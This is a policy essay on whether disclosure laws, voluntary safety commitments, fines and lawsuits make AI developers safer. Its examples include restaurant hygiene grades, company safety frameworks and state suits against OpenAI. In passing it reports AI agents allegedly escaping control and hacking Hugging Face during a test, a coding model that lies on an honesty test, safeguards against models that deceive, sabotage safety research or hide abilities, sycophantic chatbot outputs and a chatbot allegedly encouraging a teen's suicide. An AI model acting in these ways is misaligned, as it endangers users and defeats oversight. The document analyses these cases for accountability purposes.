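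For years, the standard example of successful disclosure was the hygiene grade displayed in restaurant windows in Los Angeles County. Inspectors had been visiting restaurants for years, but customers did not see the results at the door. In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy kitchens. A month later the county voted to make restaurants display their inspection results, and the rule took effect in January 1998. A score of 90 or more out of 100 earned an A, the 80s a B and the 70s a C.

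*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) reported benefits at every stage of the action cycle. It used the county's inspection records from 1996 to 1998 and tax data on the revenue of individual restaurants. Before the grades, a restaurant's revenue did not change with its hygiene score. Once restaurants had to post the cards, revenue rose by 5.7 percent at those with an A and 0.7 percent at those with a B, and fell by 1 percent at those with a C. For an average restaurant, an A was worth nearly $15,000 a year.

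Hygiene scores rose by 5.3 percent. That estimate had no comparison group of ungraded restaurants, because every restaurant received a card at its next inspection. The county also changed its scoring rules twice in the same period. Jin and Leslie adjusted for those changes, but inspectors might still have become more generous, so the economists also looked at whether fewer people were getting sick.

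They compared hospital admissions for foodborne illness in Los Angeles with those in the rest of California, and with admissions for other digestive disorders, which cleaner restaurant kitchens should not affect. Admissions for foodborne illness fell by about 20 percent. Nearly 30 jurisdictions, from New York City to South Korea, have since adopted restaurant grades. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that officials or commentators cited the 20 percent figure in 61 percent of the adoption debates it identified.

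Ho and colleagues had believed the figure. They were planning a randomised trial of restaurant grades in Seattle when they noticed that hospital admissions for food poisoning vary so much by chance that even a 20 percent drop would be hard to detect. To find out why Los Angeles had been different, they collected salmonella reports going back to 1964 and hospital records from 1983 to 2009. The original study had used hospital records from 1995 to 1999.

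The longer records show that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history hit the south of the state in the mid-1990s, apparently because of contaminated eggs from a single large ranch. The outbreak was already receding when Los Angeles began grading restaurants. Reported salmonella cases there fell from 25.2 per 100,000 people in 1994 to 11.8 in 1999. In neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade its restaurants, they fell from 24.8 to 11.0. In 1998, the first year of grading, the rate fell by 20 percent in Los Angeles and by 41 percent in Orange County.

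Ho and colleagues then ran the original model on the rest of Southern California, as if those counties had introduced grades in 1998. None had, but the model still estimated an effect about as large as the one in Los Angeles. This happened partly because the model assumed that foodborne and other digestive illnesses followed the same trend outside Los Angeles, when foodborne admissions were falling and the others were rising.

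The corrected calculation leaves no visible effect of the grades. Admissions for foodborne illness fell by about 17 percent in both Los Angeles and the rest of Southern California, while admissions for other digestive disorders rose by 8 or 9 percent in both places. The difference between the two areas is therefore about zero for each type of illness, and subtracting one difference from the other also gives about zero.

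Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion in a reply. Foodborne admissions had still fallen in Los Angeles compared with central and northern California, though not significantly compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the grades might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too, which would hide the effect in a comparison with those counties.

Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, gave good reasons to doubt this. The decline started in 1994, over three years before the grades. San Diego is about as far from Los Angeles as Hartford, Connecticut, is from New York City. Inspectors needed months to visit more than 20,000 restaurants, so any benefit should have started in Los Angeles and spread gradually, but the full drop appeared across the region in the first quarter of 1998.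 The two sides now agree that the corrected model is more trustworthy than the original.

The grades may still have been useful despite the re-analysis. Given the standard errors Ho and colleagues report for their main comparison, the data are compatible with a drop in admissions of up to about 18 percent, and also with a rise. They did not re-test the findings on inspection scores and revenue, and have no evidence against those findings. Separately, *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study of hygiene scores on the review site Yelp, found that posting the scores reduced customers' intention to buy from low-scoring San Francisco restaurants by 12 percent relative to the city's other restaurants.

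The evidence is weakest on whether better scores mean safer food. The Transparency Policy Project, whose directors wrote *Full Disclosure*, still lists the falls in hospital admissions among the benefits of restaurant grading, but it also reports Ho's findings of grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring in New York. An AI company under pressure to improve a safety score could also raise it without making its models safer, and nobody has records comparable to those on salmonella to check whether this has happened.

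### The histories in the California Report

In September 2024, the month he vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047, California Governor Gavin Newsom asked three academic leaders for advice on governing AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) was the result, and it appeared about three months before he signed SB 53. It draws on evidence from the histories of consumer products, energy and the internet, and recommends a "trust but verify" approach.

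By the 1950s, cigarette makers had evidence that smoking caused cancer, some of it from their own research, but they told the public that the question was open. Much of what they knew came out only through leaks and lawsuits in the 1990s. Oil-company scientists accurately forecast global warming in the 1970s and 1980s, but their employers spent years casting doubt on it. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that governments should use industry's expertise but need independent ways to verify its claims. They also conclude from the internet's development that early design choices can shape a technology for decades.

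Histories such as those of tobacco and oil don't measure the effect of a disclosure law, because they have no comparison group. The tobacco and oil cases are also famous because the concealment was so harmful. Companies that quietly fixed a danger they found, or whose alarming result turned out to be a mistake, are less likely to be written about. Bommasani and colleagues include some examples of good outcomes, but too few to show how often companies hide what they know.

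They defend using such material by arguing that the science of evaluating AI is too immature for the standards of medicine, where randomised trials are often available. That is reasonable if the aim is to learn what could go wrong. The history of tobacco shows that a company can withhold a deadly finding for decades, and an AI developer might do the same. But that history is weaker evidence that publishing the facts would be enough. American cigarette packets have carried a health warning since 1966, and the smoking rate still took almost forty years to halve.

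### How far the lessons apply to AI

In these studies, disclosure worked best where outsiders could count the harm and a trusted inspector checked the facts. The water utilities are a partial exception, since their customers had few alternatives and the utilities did their own testing.

| Condition | Where it held | How far it holds for frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measurable harm | Injuries in mines, violations at workplaces | Partly. Outsiders can count break-ins and working attacks on safeguards, but not deaths in a catastrophe that has not happened. |
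| Simple scores | Letter grades in restaurant windows | Poorly. Developers use different tests, and the best-known index grades their openness, not their safety. |
| Users with alternatives | Diners, and investors who can sell their shares | Partly. Business customers can switch between several developers, but a stranger harmed by a model cannot. |
| Frequent events | Restaurant inspections about twice a year, tens of thousands of OSHA inspections | Poorly for catastrophes, better for minor incidents and failed tests. |
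| A credible inspector | OSHA and county health inspectors | Partly. Government testers are skilled but mostly need the developer's permission, and Illinois audits start only in 2028. |

Governments could address most of these gaps, for example by giving testers a right of access or requiring a common set of tests so that buyers could compare the results. But catastrophes would still be too rare to learn from.

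Suppose a careless developer has a 1 in 100 chance each year of causing a catastrophe, and a careful one has a 1 in 1,000 chance. After ten years, the careless developer would still have a clean record nine times out of ten, so customers and regulators who looked only at past harm would usually see no difference between the two companies.

This strengthens the case for making developers report near misses and other warning signs. The assumption that a company with fewer warning signs is less likely to cause a disaster is sensible but unproven. Economists still can't say whether better restaurant hygiene scores in Los Angeles prevented any hospital admissions, even though Los Angeles had about 1,700 laboratory-confirmed salmonella cases a year in the late 1990s.

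## Whether developers keep their published safety commitments

Outsiders can't yet measure an AI model's safety very well, but they can check whether its developer did what it promised. Suppose Larkfield, the invented company whose model could hack drug pumps, had publicly promised to test every new model for hacking skills and to hold back any dangerous one until it had safeguards. A reporter could ask for the test results without knowing anything about software security. An engineer whose manager told her to skip the test could reply that the company had promised to run it, which would carry more weight than her own opinion. If Larkfield deleted the promise, anyone who had kept the old version could see what had changed.

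In California, SB 53 now penalises developers for breaking their published safety frameworks, so an engineer could object that skipping a test the framework requires is illegal. Developers must review their frameworks at least once a year, according to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53*, but a company can use the review to weaken a promise.

### The White House commitments

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight promises to the White House. They would attack their own models to find weaknesses, share information about risks, protect model weights from theft and reward outsiders who report flaws. They would also label AI-generated images and audio, report on what their models can do, study the risks to society, and use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change. Eight more companies made the same promises that September, and Apple did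 so in July 2024.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned these promises into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them for all 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each company separately and agreed on 76 percent of the answers, and the whole team then settled the rest.

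The 16 companies scored 54 percent on average. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and eleven companies scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing non-public information with the government. All 16 described what their models can do, which they would want to tell customers anyway.

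A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence that a company had kept its promise, not that the company broke it. The companies had promised to report publicly on their models, but not to publish evidence about the other seven commitments. Some had good reason not to disclose how they protect model weights, since the details could help a thief. The researchers reply that at least one company met each of their three tests on weight security, so the others could probably have disclosed more.

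The scoring was also generous in places. Companies averaged 92 percent on labelling AI-generated images and sound, partly because the half that made no image or audio models got the points automatically. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

A bigger problem is that we can't tell from the scores what the companies would have done without the promises. The seven that signed first averaged 69 percent, compared with 45 percent for those that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group scored higher because its business practices fitted the commitments better. If so, these companies may have promised to do what they were already doing. To measure the effect of signing, researchers would need to know how each company behaved beforehand,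 or how similar companies that never signed behaved. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they have done to keep a promise about six months after making it.

### The frameworks promised in Seoul

At an international AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies each promised to publish a safety framework, a promise that was easier to check. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the pledge, especially the commitment to halt models that pose extreme risks, but said governments would have to add regulation, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

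Four more companies signed later, bringing the total to twenty. By December 2025, twelve of them had published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025): Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list, names six signatories without one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had covered only AI that runs on its devices.

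The first framework dates from September 2023, before the Seoul commitments, but METR's original comparison, in August 2024, covered only three, so most of the companies probably wrote theirs after promising to do so. The deadline was February 2025. xAI published a draft that month, made up largely of placeholders, and a fuller version six months late, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks changes to the companies' safety policies. It is less clear whether the other companies rushed to meet the deadline, and some may have planned a framework before Seoul.

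METR counted how many of the twelve frameworks contain each of nine common elements.

| Element | Frameworks that include it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on how people can use a released model | 12 |
| Some internal or external oversight of the policy | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Protection of model weights | 11 |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
| A timetable for testing | 9 |
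| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Testing hard enough to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

These elements are supposed to work together. OpenAI's framework, for instance, has two thresholds for each kind of danger. If a model reaches "High", OpenAI may not release it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. If it reaches "Critical", OpenAI needs safeguards even during development. But a company that never commits to rigorous testing could stay below its own thresholds by running weak tests. All twelve companies can also change their promises, because each reserves a way to update its framework.

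### Grades from independent experts

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies about twice a year. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 from public documents, news reports and a survey, which five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. The areas covered 37 indicators, and each expert decided how much weight to give them. The institute averaged the results on the American school scale, where an A is worth 4 and an F is worth 0. The earlier scores below come from the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

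| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Safety framework, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) | C |
| Meta | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) | C- |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) | D- |
| xAI | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) | D |
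| DeepSeek | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | 0.33 (F) | F |

Small changes in these scores mean little, because the institute had added two indicators and a new expert since December. OpenAI, for example, dropped a grade by losing 0.03 points. xAI's fall is harder to dismiss, though this was also the first time xAI didn't answer the survey, so the experts had less information about it.

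The institute can't verify what companies tell it, so it has to assume that their official reports are true. It also has strong opinions. Its chair, Max Tegmark, said when it published the index that AI companies are "sprinting toward a cliff", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). One of the 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is a broad scientific consensus that it would be safe, so a company could keep all its promises and still lose marks.

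SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in AI risk management, rates only the frameworks and last updated its ratings in July 2026. It looks at how a company finds risks, whether the company has set measurable thresholds for the risk it will tolerate, what it does to reduce the risk, and who is responsible. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence, but its own experts assigned the grades. Agreement between the two ratings would therefore be weaker confirmation than agreement between two separate investigations.

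### The retreat from promises to pause

The institute's experts found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their pledges to pause on their own if a model came close to a danger threshold. Anthropic, for example, rewrote its policy in February 2026 and gave up its core commitment to pause. A few months earlier, METR had counted all four among the eight companies with conditions for halting development.

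Anthropic and OpenAI now say they support the option of a slowdown or pause, and the head of Google DeepMind has said he would support one too. But according to the Future of Life Institute, they would stop only if well-funded rivals in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time under terms everyone could verify. The companies haven't said what would trigger such a pause or who would decide when it ended.

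The companies' argument has some merit, because a careful developer that stops alone may only let a careless one take the lead. But the companies knew they had rivals when they made the original promises. In a statement published by the Future of Life Institute, Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist on the panel, accuses companies of planning to release new systems even when this is demonstrably unsafe.

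The public could see these reversals because the companies had published their original promises, but the reversals may have done the companies little harm. The panel urged Anthropic to restore its pledge, yet Anthropic's overall score barely changed and it still ranked first. Anthropic may have made up the lost marks in other areas, and its rivals had also backed away from their commitments.

### Three disputed releases

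The Midas Project has accused several developers of breaking promises that were still in force. Three of its cases concern specific releases, and the companies dispute or explain each one.

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. The company announced in the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* that it was treating the model as "High" in cybersecurity, the first time it had done so at a launch, although it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that threshold. OpenAI's framework requires extra safeguards for models with such skills, in case they deceive people, sabotage safety research or hide what they can do. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards and had thereby broken SB 53.

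OpenAI answered that the watchdog had misread the framework, Fortune (2026) reported. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model. In OpenAI's view, a model needs the extra safeguards only if it can also work on its own for long periods. Gallagher points out that OpenAI admits it has no robust way to measure this ability. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, examined the framework and concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

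OpenAI deserves some credit for being cautious about the threshold and for disclosing how it interpreted its own rule. But that interpretation makes a safeguard depend on an ability that OpenAI can't reliably measure, so the company might never have to apply the safeguard. OpenAI also published the interpretation together with the model, so outsiders had no chance to object before the release.

On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model. The new version scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had promised in its framework to run new safety evaluations whenever an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

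The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published any evaluations of Deep Think. A spokesperson first replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. After a follow-up question, Google added that it had also run more evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher takes this as a sign that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along.

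That suspicion is reasonable, but the timing doesn't prove it. Google may also have kept its promise to run evaluations, since the dispute is partly about whether it published them. Its first answer is still poor, because a model whose score on a reasoning test more than doubles has materially improved, whichever model it is built on. California also requires a transparency report for any substantially modified version of a frontier model, so companies and regulators will need to agree on when an update counts as a substantial modification.

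xAI had made the most precise promise of the three. In August 2025 it committed not to deploy a model that lies more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 percent. xAI's explanation was that the threshold didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that a dishonest model may be more dangerous when it carries out tasks by itself, as coding models often do. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49 percent, just inside the limit.

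This looks like the clearest breach, unless the framework contains an exception for coding models. But even xAI left itself some discretion by describing its thresholds and procedures, in a passage METR quotes, as ones that it "may utilize". The Future of Life Institute's experts found no procedure at xAI that links crossing a threshold to a release decision.

California's authorities don't appear to have issued a finding under SB 53 in any of these disputes. They couldn't have penalised xAI under it for Grok Code Fast 1, which came out months before the law took effect.

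On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists on its cover the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped.

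The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta calls OpenAI's promises about safety and security deceptive. OpenAI replies that the state is singling it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports on the attack. No court has ruled on these claims yet. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) notes that the law Bonta is using prohibits "unfair" or "fraudulent" business practices in general. If he wins, developers will therefore have to be careful about every public assurance they give, including those outside their frameworks.

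### Whether the promises improved anything

Gallagher concludes from the disputes that developers tend not to keep safety commitments that conflict with releasing a model. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted this in July 2024. They argued that the investors and computing companies that fund expensive training runs won't tolerate promises that reduce their returns, so even a company that starts out caring about safety will face pressure to drop such promises.

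The disputes and the weakened pause pledges both fit that prediction. But a watchdog that looks for violations will mostly find violations, and three cases are too few to show how often companies keep their commitments. A developer that delays a model for a month because of its framework may never mention the delay. Companies do sometimes hold back. The Future of Life Institute credits them with judging some of their 2026 models too consequential to release without robust restrictions, and Anthropic released Fable 5 as a safeguarded successor to Mythos. It is hard to say whether they did so because of their frameworks, since they also had lawsuits and government intervention to worry about.

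On a more favourable reading, the promises improved general practice even though companies broke some of them. No company had a published safety framework in the summer of 2023, but twelve did by the end of 2025. The frameworks have also become more thorough. Google DeepMind's now covers manipulation, misalignment and internal use, and Meta's explains in more detail how it identifies risks.

Some of this improvement probably came from legislation. The Future of Life Institute found that five companies published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. But legislators in California and New York based their laws on frameworks companies were already publishing, partly because they needed an approach the industry could accept. The voluntary promises may therefore have mattered most as a basis for binding law. The drawback is that companies still write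 the standards. Anthropic, for example, complied with the California law through a separate document that is thinner than its voluntary policy.

Longer frameworks don't prove that companies behave more safely, or even more openly. Average scores on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell between 2024 and 2025, though partly because the questions changed. Exame notes that signatories of the European code of practice tend to score slightly higher, but companies that are already more open may be more willing to sign. Gallagher cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in which more than 100 experts found that the frameworks' effectiveness remains uncertain.

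Companies have mostly kept the safety promises that are easy to keep, such as describing what a model can do or publishing a framework. They have been much less reliable about promises that could delay a release, and four of the leading developers have weakened the most demanding one, to stop development. That promise is also unusually hard for outsiders to check, because it applies only when tests reveal a serious danger, and the company usually runs the tests.

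## How fines, lawsuits and investigations change a developer's choices

A law that fines developers for breaking their published safety frameworks gives them a reason to keep even the promises that delay a release. The strength of that reason depends on the size of the fine, how likely the company is to have to pay it, and how much the company gains by breaking the promise.

### When a fine is large enough to deter

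The economist Gary Becker set out the basic condition in 1968. A company that cares only about profit will obey a rule if

p × F > G

where p is the chance that it will have to pay a penalty, F is the size of the penalty, and G is what it gains by breaking the rule. The chance p is usually smaller than it first appears, because someone has to discover the breach, an attorney general has to decide to sue, and the state has to win or extract a settlement. If each of these is an even chance, p is one in eight.

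| Law | Maximum fine | Who pursues it |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Attorney General, in court |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Attorney General, in court |
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission |

Illinois also enforces SB 315 through civil penalties. Once its yearly audits begin in 2028, breaches should be more likely to be detected there than in the other two states, because auditors will look for breaches that an attorney general might never hear about. New York's new enforcement unit may have a similar effect.

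Suppose Larkfield, the invented company from earlier, has grown to $40 billion in annual revenue. Its framework requires one more week of tests on a new model. Skipping them and releasing the model a week early would add 10 percent to that week's revenue.

1. Larkfield takes in about $769 million in a normal week, so the early release is worth about $77 million.
2. A $1 million fine can't deter it. Even if punishment were certain, the company would keep almost 99 percent of the gain.
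3. A fine of 3 percent of annual revenue would be $1.2 billion. That exceeds the gain once the chance of punishment passes about 6.4 percent, which is $77 million divided by $1.2 billion.

The result is sensitive to the assumptions. The $77 million is revenue, not profit, so the true gain may be smaller, though it may be larger if customers who come for the new model stay for years. A fine deters a company less if it expects to pay years later. If Larkfield expects to pay in five years and discounts future costs by 10 percent a year, $1.2 billion is worth about $745 million today, and the threshold rises to just over 10 percent. The European figure is also a ceiling. If Larkfield expected the Commission to impose a tenth of the maximum, it would skip the tests unless it thought the chance of punishment was above 64 percent.

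An attorney general might get around a low cap on fines by counting many violations. Under SB 53, the early release would stop being worthwhile for Larkfield only if it committed at least 77 violations and was certain to pay the maximum for each. That seems unlikely for one skipped week of tests.

The American fines are too small to deter a large developer that compares them with what it would earn from a breach. Many companies don't make that comparison, and their staff simply follow their lawyers' advice on what the law requires. For such a company, making a promise legally binding may matter more than the size of the fine, but this habit of compliance is unreliable when a competitor is about to release a better model.

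### What the formula leaves out

Lawsuits can have consequences for a developer well beyond a fine. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor interviewed in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026), sees two possible benefits of California's case against OpenAI. A judge could order the company to monitor its agents better and add other safeguards, and the state could get a fuller account of what happened through discovery, when each side must hand over evidence.

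A court order can cost a company far more than the fines in the state laws. If a judge kept Larkfield's model off the market for four weeks, the company would lose about $308 million in extra revenue, roughly 300 times the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53.

Documents that a company hands over in discovery may also help journalists, legislators and other plaintiffs. But Myrow, who covers lawsuits against Silicon Valley companies, cautions that the public sees them only if the parties don't settle before trial. A company with damaging documents has a strong reason to settle.

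Developers can also use legal discovery to seek information from their critics. In 2025 OpenAI used its legal dispute with Elon Musk to subpoena critics including the Midas Project and Encode, which had helped draft SB 53, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. An Encode lawyer accused OpenAI of intimidation, saying it had demanded his communications with California lawmakers about the bill. OpenAI replied that it was looking for ties between its critics and Musk or other competitors.

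Even an investigation that finds nothing takes up executives' and engineers' time. In June 2026, a coalition of 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI for documents about advertising, user retention, health data, children, older users and its models' tendency to flatter people (Lyn, 2026, *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general*, citing a Wall Street Journal article).

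A lawsuit can cost a developer even more when the company is preparing to sell shares. OpenAI confidentially filed to go public that month, and The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* noted that the lawsuit added legal risk to an already complicated listing. Investors who fear a large judgment may offer less for the shares, and for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, even a small drop in price is a larger loss than any fine in the table.

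Florida is also trying to make OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. Shareholders bear most of the cost when a company pays a fine, while the executive who approved the release may still get a bonus. Personal liability, if a court accepts it, would put some of the cost on the person who made the decision.

These extra costs are an imperfect deterrent because an innocent company pays many of them too. It still has to hire lawyers, answer subpoenas and explain itself to investors. A company's incentive to be careful depends on how much more it expects to pay if it is careless. If attorneys general sue whichever company is best known, that company's costs will be high, but carelessness may add little to them.

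### OpenAI's restructuring

The best evidence that officials changed a developer's plans comes from OpenAI's proposed restructuring, where they didn't need to threaten a fine. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later ran its business through a company that the nonprofit controlled. In December 2024 it proposed turning that company into a public benefit corporation, which may weigh a public purpose against profit. The nonprofit would have held shares in the new corporation but given up control.

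Attorneys general enforce the rule that a charity's assets must serve its stated purpose. OpenAI was a Delaware nonprofit headquartered in California, so the attorneys general of both states could challenge the plan. Public Citizen, a consumer group, had already been pressing California to act. Its *New Musk Lawsuit Provides Evidence that OpenAI Has Abandoned its Nonprofit Mission* urged Attorney General Rob Bonta for a second time to investigate OpenAI's nonprofit status.

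In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. The two attorneys general let the restructuring go ahead that October after OpenAI agreed to conditions. Bonta signed a binding agreement that committed OpenAI to safety measures, including an internal committee that reviews the safety and security of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a newsletter summarising a Politico report.

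The timing is consistent with outside pressure, since OpenAI published one plan, faced review and then published a different one. OpenAI also said it had changed course after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general. It had some reason to flatter officials whose approval it still needed, but few companies like to admit that regulators made them give up part of a plan, which makes the explanation more believable.

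A good comparison is harder to find here, because no other leading developer was a charity trying to restructure. Musk was also suing to stop the change, and former employees and nonprofit groups were campaigning against it. The lawsuit and the campaigns probably contributed to the outcome, but the attorneys general had the most direct power over it.

It is less clear whether the agreement made OpenAI's models safer. The agreement mainly made the existing safety committee harder to abolish. Less than a year later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and Bonta, who had approved the restructuring, is now suing the company. This doesn't prove that the conditions were useless, since nobody knows how OpenAI would have behaved without them. But a change in who controls a company doesn't necessarily make its staff run tests more carefully.

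The attorneys general had so much influence because OpenAI needed them to approve its restructuring. The Decoder reported that the new structure could value the company at up to $500 billion. The attorneys general were acting more like a licensing authority than a prosecutor, who has to find and prove a breach after it happens. But a restructuring happens once, and they lose most of this bargaining power when they approve it.

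### Chatbots and teenagers

The two attorneys general also used the review of OpenAI's restructuring to raise concerns about the safety of ChatGPT's users. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. Bonta and his Delaware counterpart, Kathleen Jennings, met the company and wrote to its board. They reminded the board that the restructuring was "subject to review", according to Mondaq's *Too Much Chatter?*, and argued that a charity meant to benefit humanity must first make sure it does no harm.

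OpenAI announced parental controls within days of the lawsuit and introduced them about a month later. It also said it would try to predict users' ages. Bloomberg Government reported in *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) that by late September California Attorney General Rob Bonta was "encouraged" by the company's actions and by a talk with Altman.

OpenAI had probably been working on some of these features already, because it's difficult to design and release parental controls for such a large product in a month. The lawsuit may have affected when they came out more than whether they did. On 25 August, the day before the parents sued, Bonta and 44 other attorneys general had also written to 12 AI companies about sexual conversations between chatbots and children. *Attorney General Bonta Warns AI Companies*, from the California Attorney General's office,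 lists OpenAI among the recipients. Outside pressure very likely hastened the changes, but the lawsuit, the letter and the pending restructuring all fell within the same few weeks, so no one can say how much each contributed.

Character.AI, which isn't a frontier developer but faced the same kind of lawsuits, made a larger change. Its users talk to invented characters, and many had formed close attachments to them. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had talked to its chatbots for months. Character.AI added some protections for teenagers over the following year. In October 2025 it announced that it would bar people under 18 from open-ended conversations, and the ban took full effect that November.

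Character.AI was unusually direct about its reasons for the ban, citing news reports and questions from regulators. The ban also meant giving up part of its audience, so it is harder to dismiss as a gesture. The letter from the 45 attorneys general was probably not the main reason, because Character.AI wasn't one of the 12 recipients. More likely reasons are the growing number of lawsuits from parents, a new California law on companion chatbots that Governor Newsom had signed two weeks earlier, and a US Senate bill to keep minors off such services.

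Comparing the two companies doesn't help much in working out whether pressure caused their changes. Both acted within the same few months, but both were under pressure, and there is no company without that pressure to compare them with. They may have acted differently because their products differ. A general assistant that students use for homework can add parental controls, whereas Character.AI's main activity was what had led to the lawsuits.

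The changes have lasted so far, but outside pressure has also continued, so we can't yet tell whether the safeguards would survive without it. OpenAI kept the parental controls and in August 2026 added ChatGPT for Teens, a set of features with stricter safeguards, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* describes a December 2025 letter in which 42 attorneys general demanded safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs" from Character.AI's maker and other companies.

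### Grok's sexualised images

xAI changed its product faster than OpenAI or Character.AI, but less completely. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X got Grok, xAI's chatbot, to produce large numbers of sexualised images of real women and children. They used some of them to harass people on the network.

On 9 January xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok over the next two days, and the British media regulator Ofcom opened an investigation on 12 January. On 14 January X announced that Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing. California opened an investigation the same day. The bans and the British investigation came early enough that they could have prompted the restriction on editing, but California's investigation could have done so only if the company knew about it in advance.

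The strongest evidence that the law influenced X is that it said it would block users from generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear only where such images were illegal. The company and the technology were the same everywhere, so the law explains why this restriction varied by location. Embarrassment over the images would have given X a reason to block them worldwide.

xAI's fix was incomplete. On 23 January, 35 attorneys general demanded stronger action from the company, according to Bloomberg Government. When Reuters journalists tested Grok in early February, it still often produced sexualised images of people, even after the journalists told it that those people did not consent. xAI seems to have done enough to answer the most urgent complaints without making sure that the safeguard worked.

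Anyone could see the images in this case and test whether the restrictions worked, and the victims could complain. Regulators will rarely have these advantages with catastrophic risks. For example, a reporter can't quickly check whether a developer has stopped its models from helping to design a pathogen.

### The state lawsuits over ChatGPT

In 2026 the states moved from sending letters to filing lawsuits. Florida was first, suing OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the Florida Attorney General's office accuses them of hiding serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings. The state wants up to $10,000 for each violation, plus damages and the surrender of profits, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

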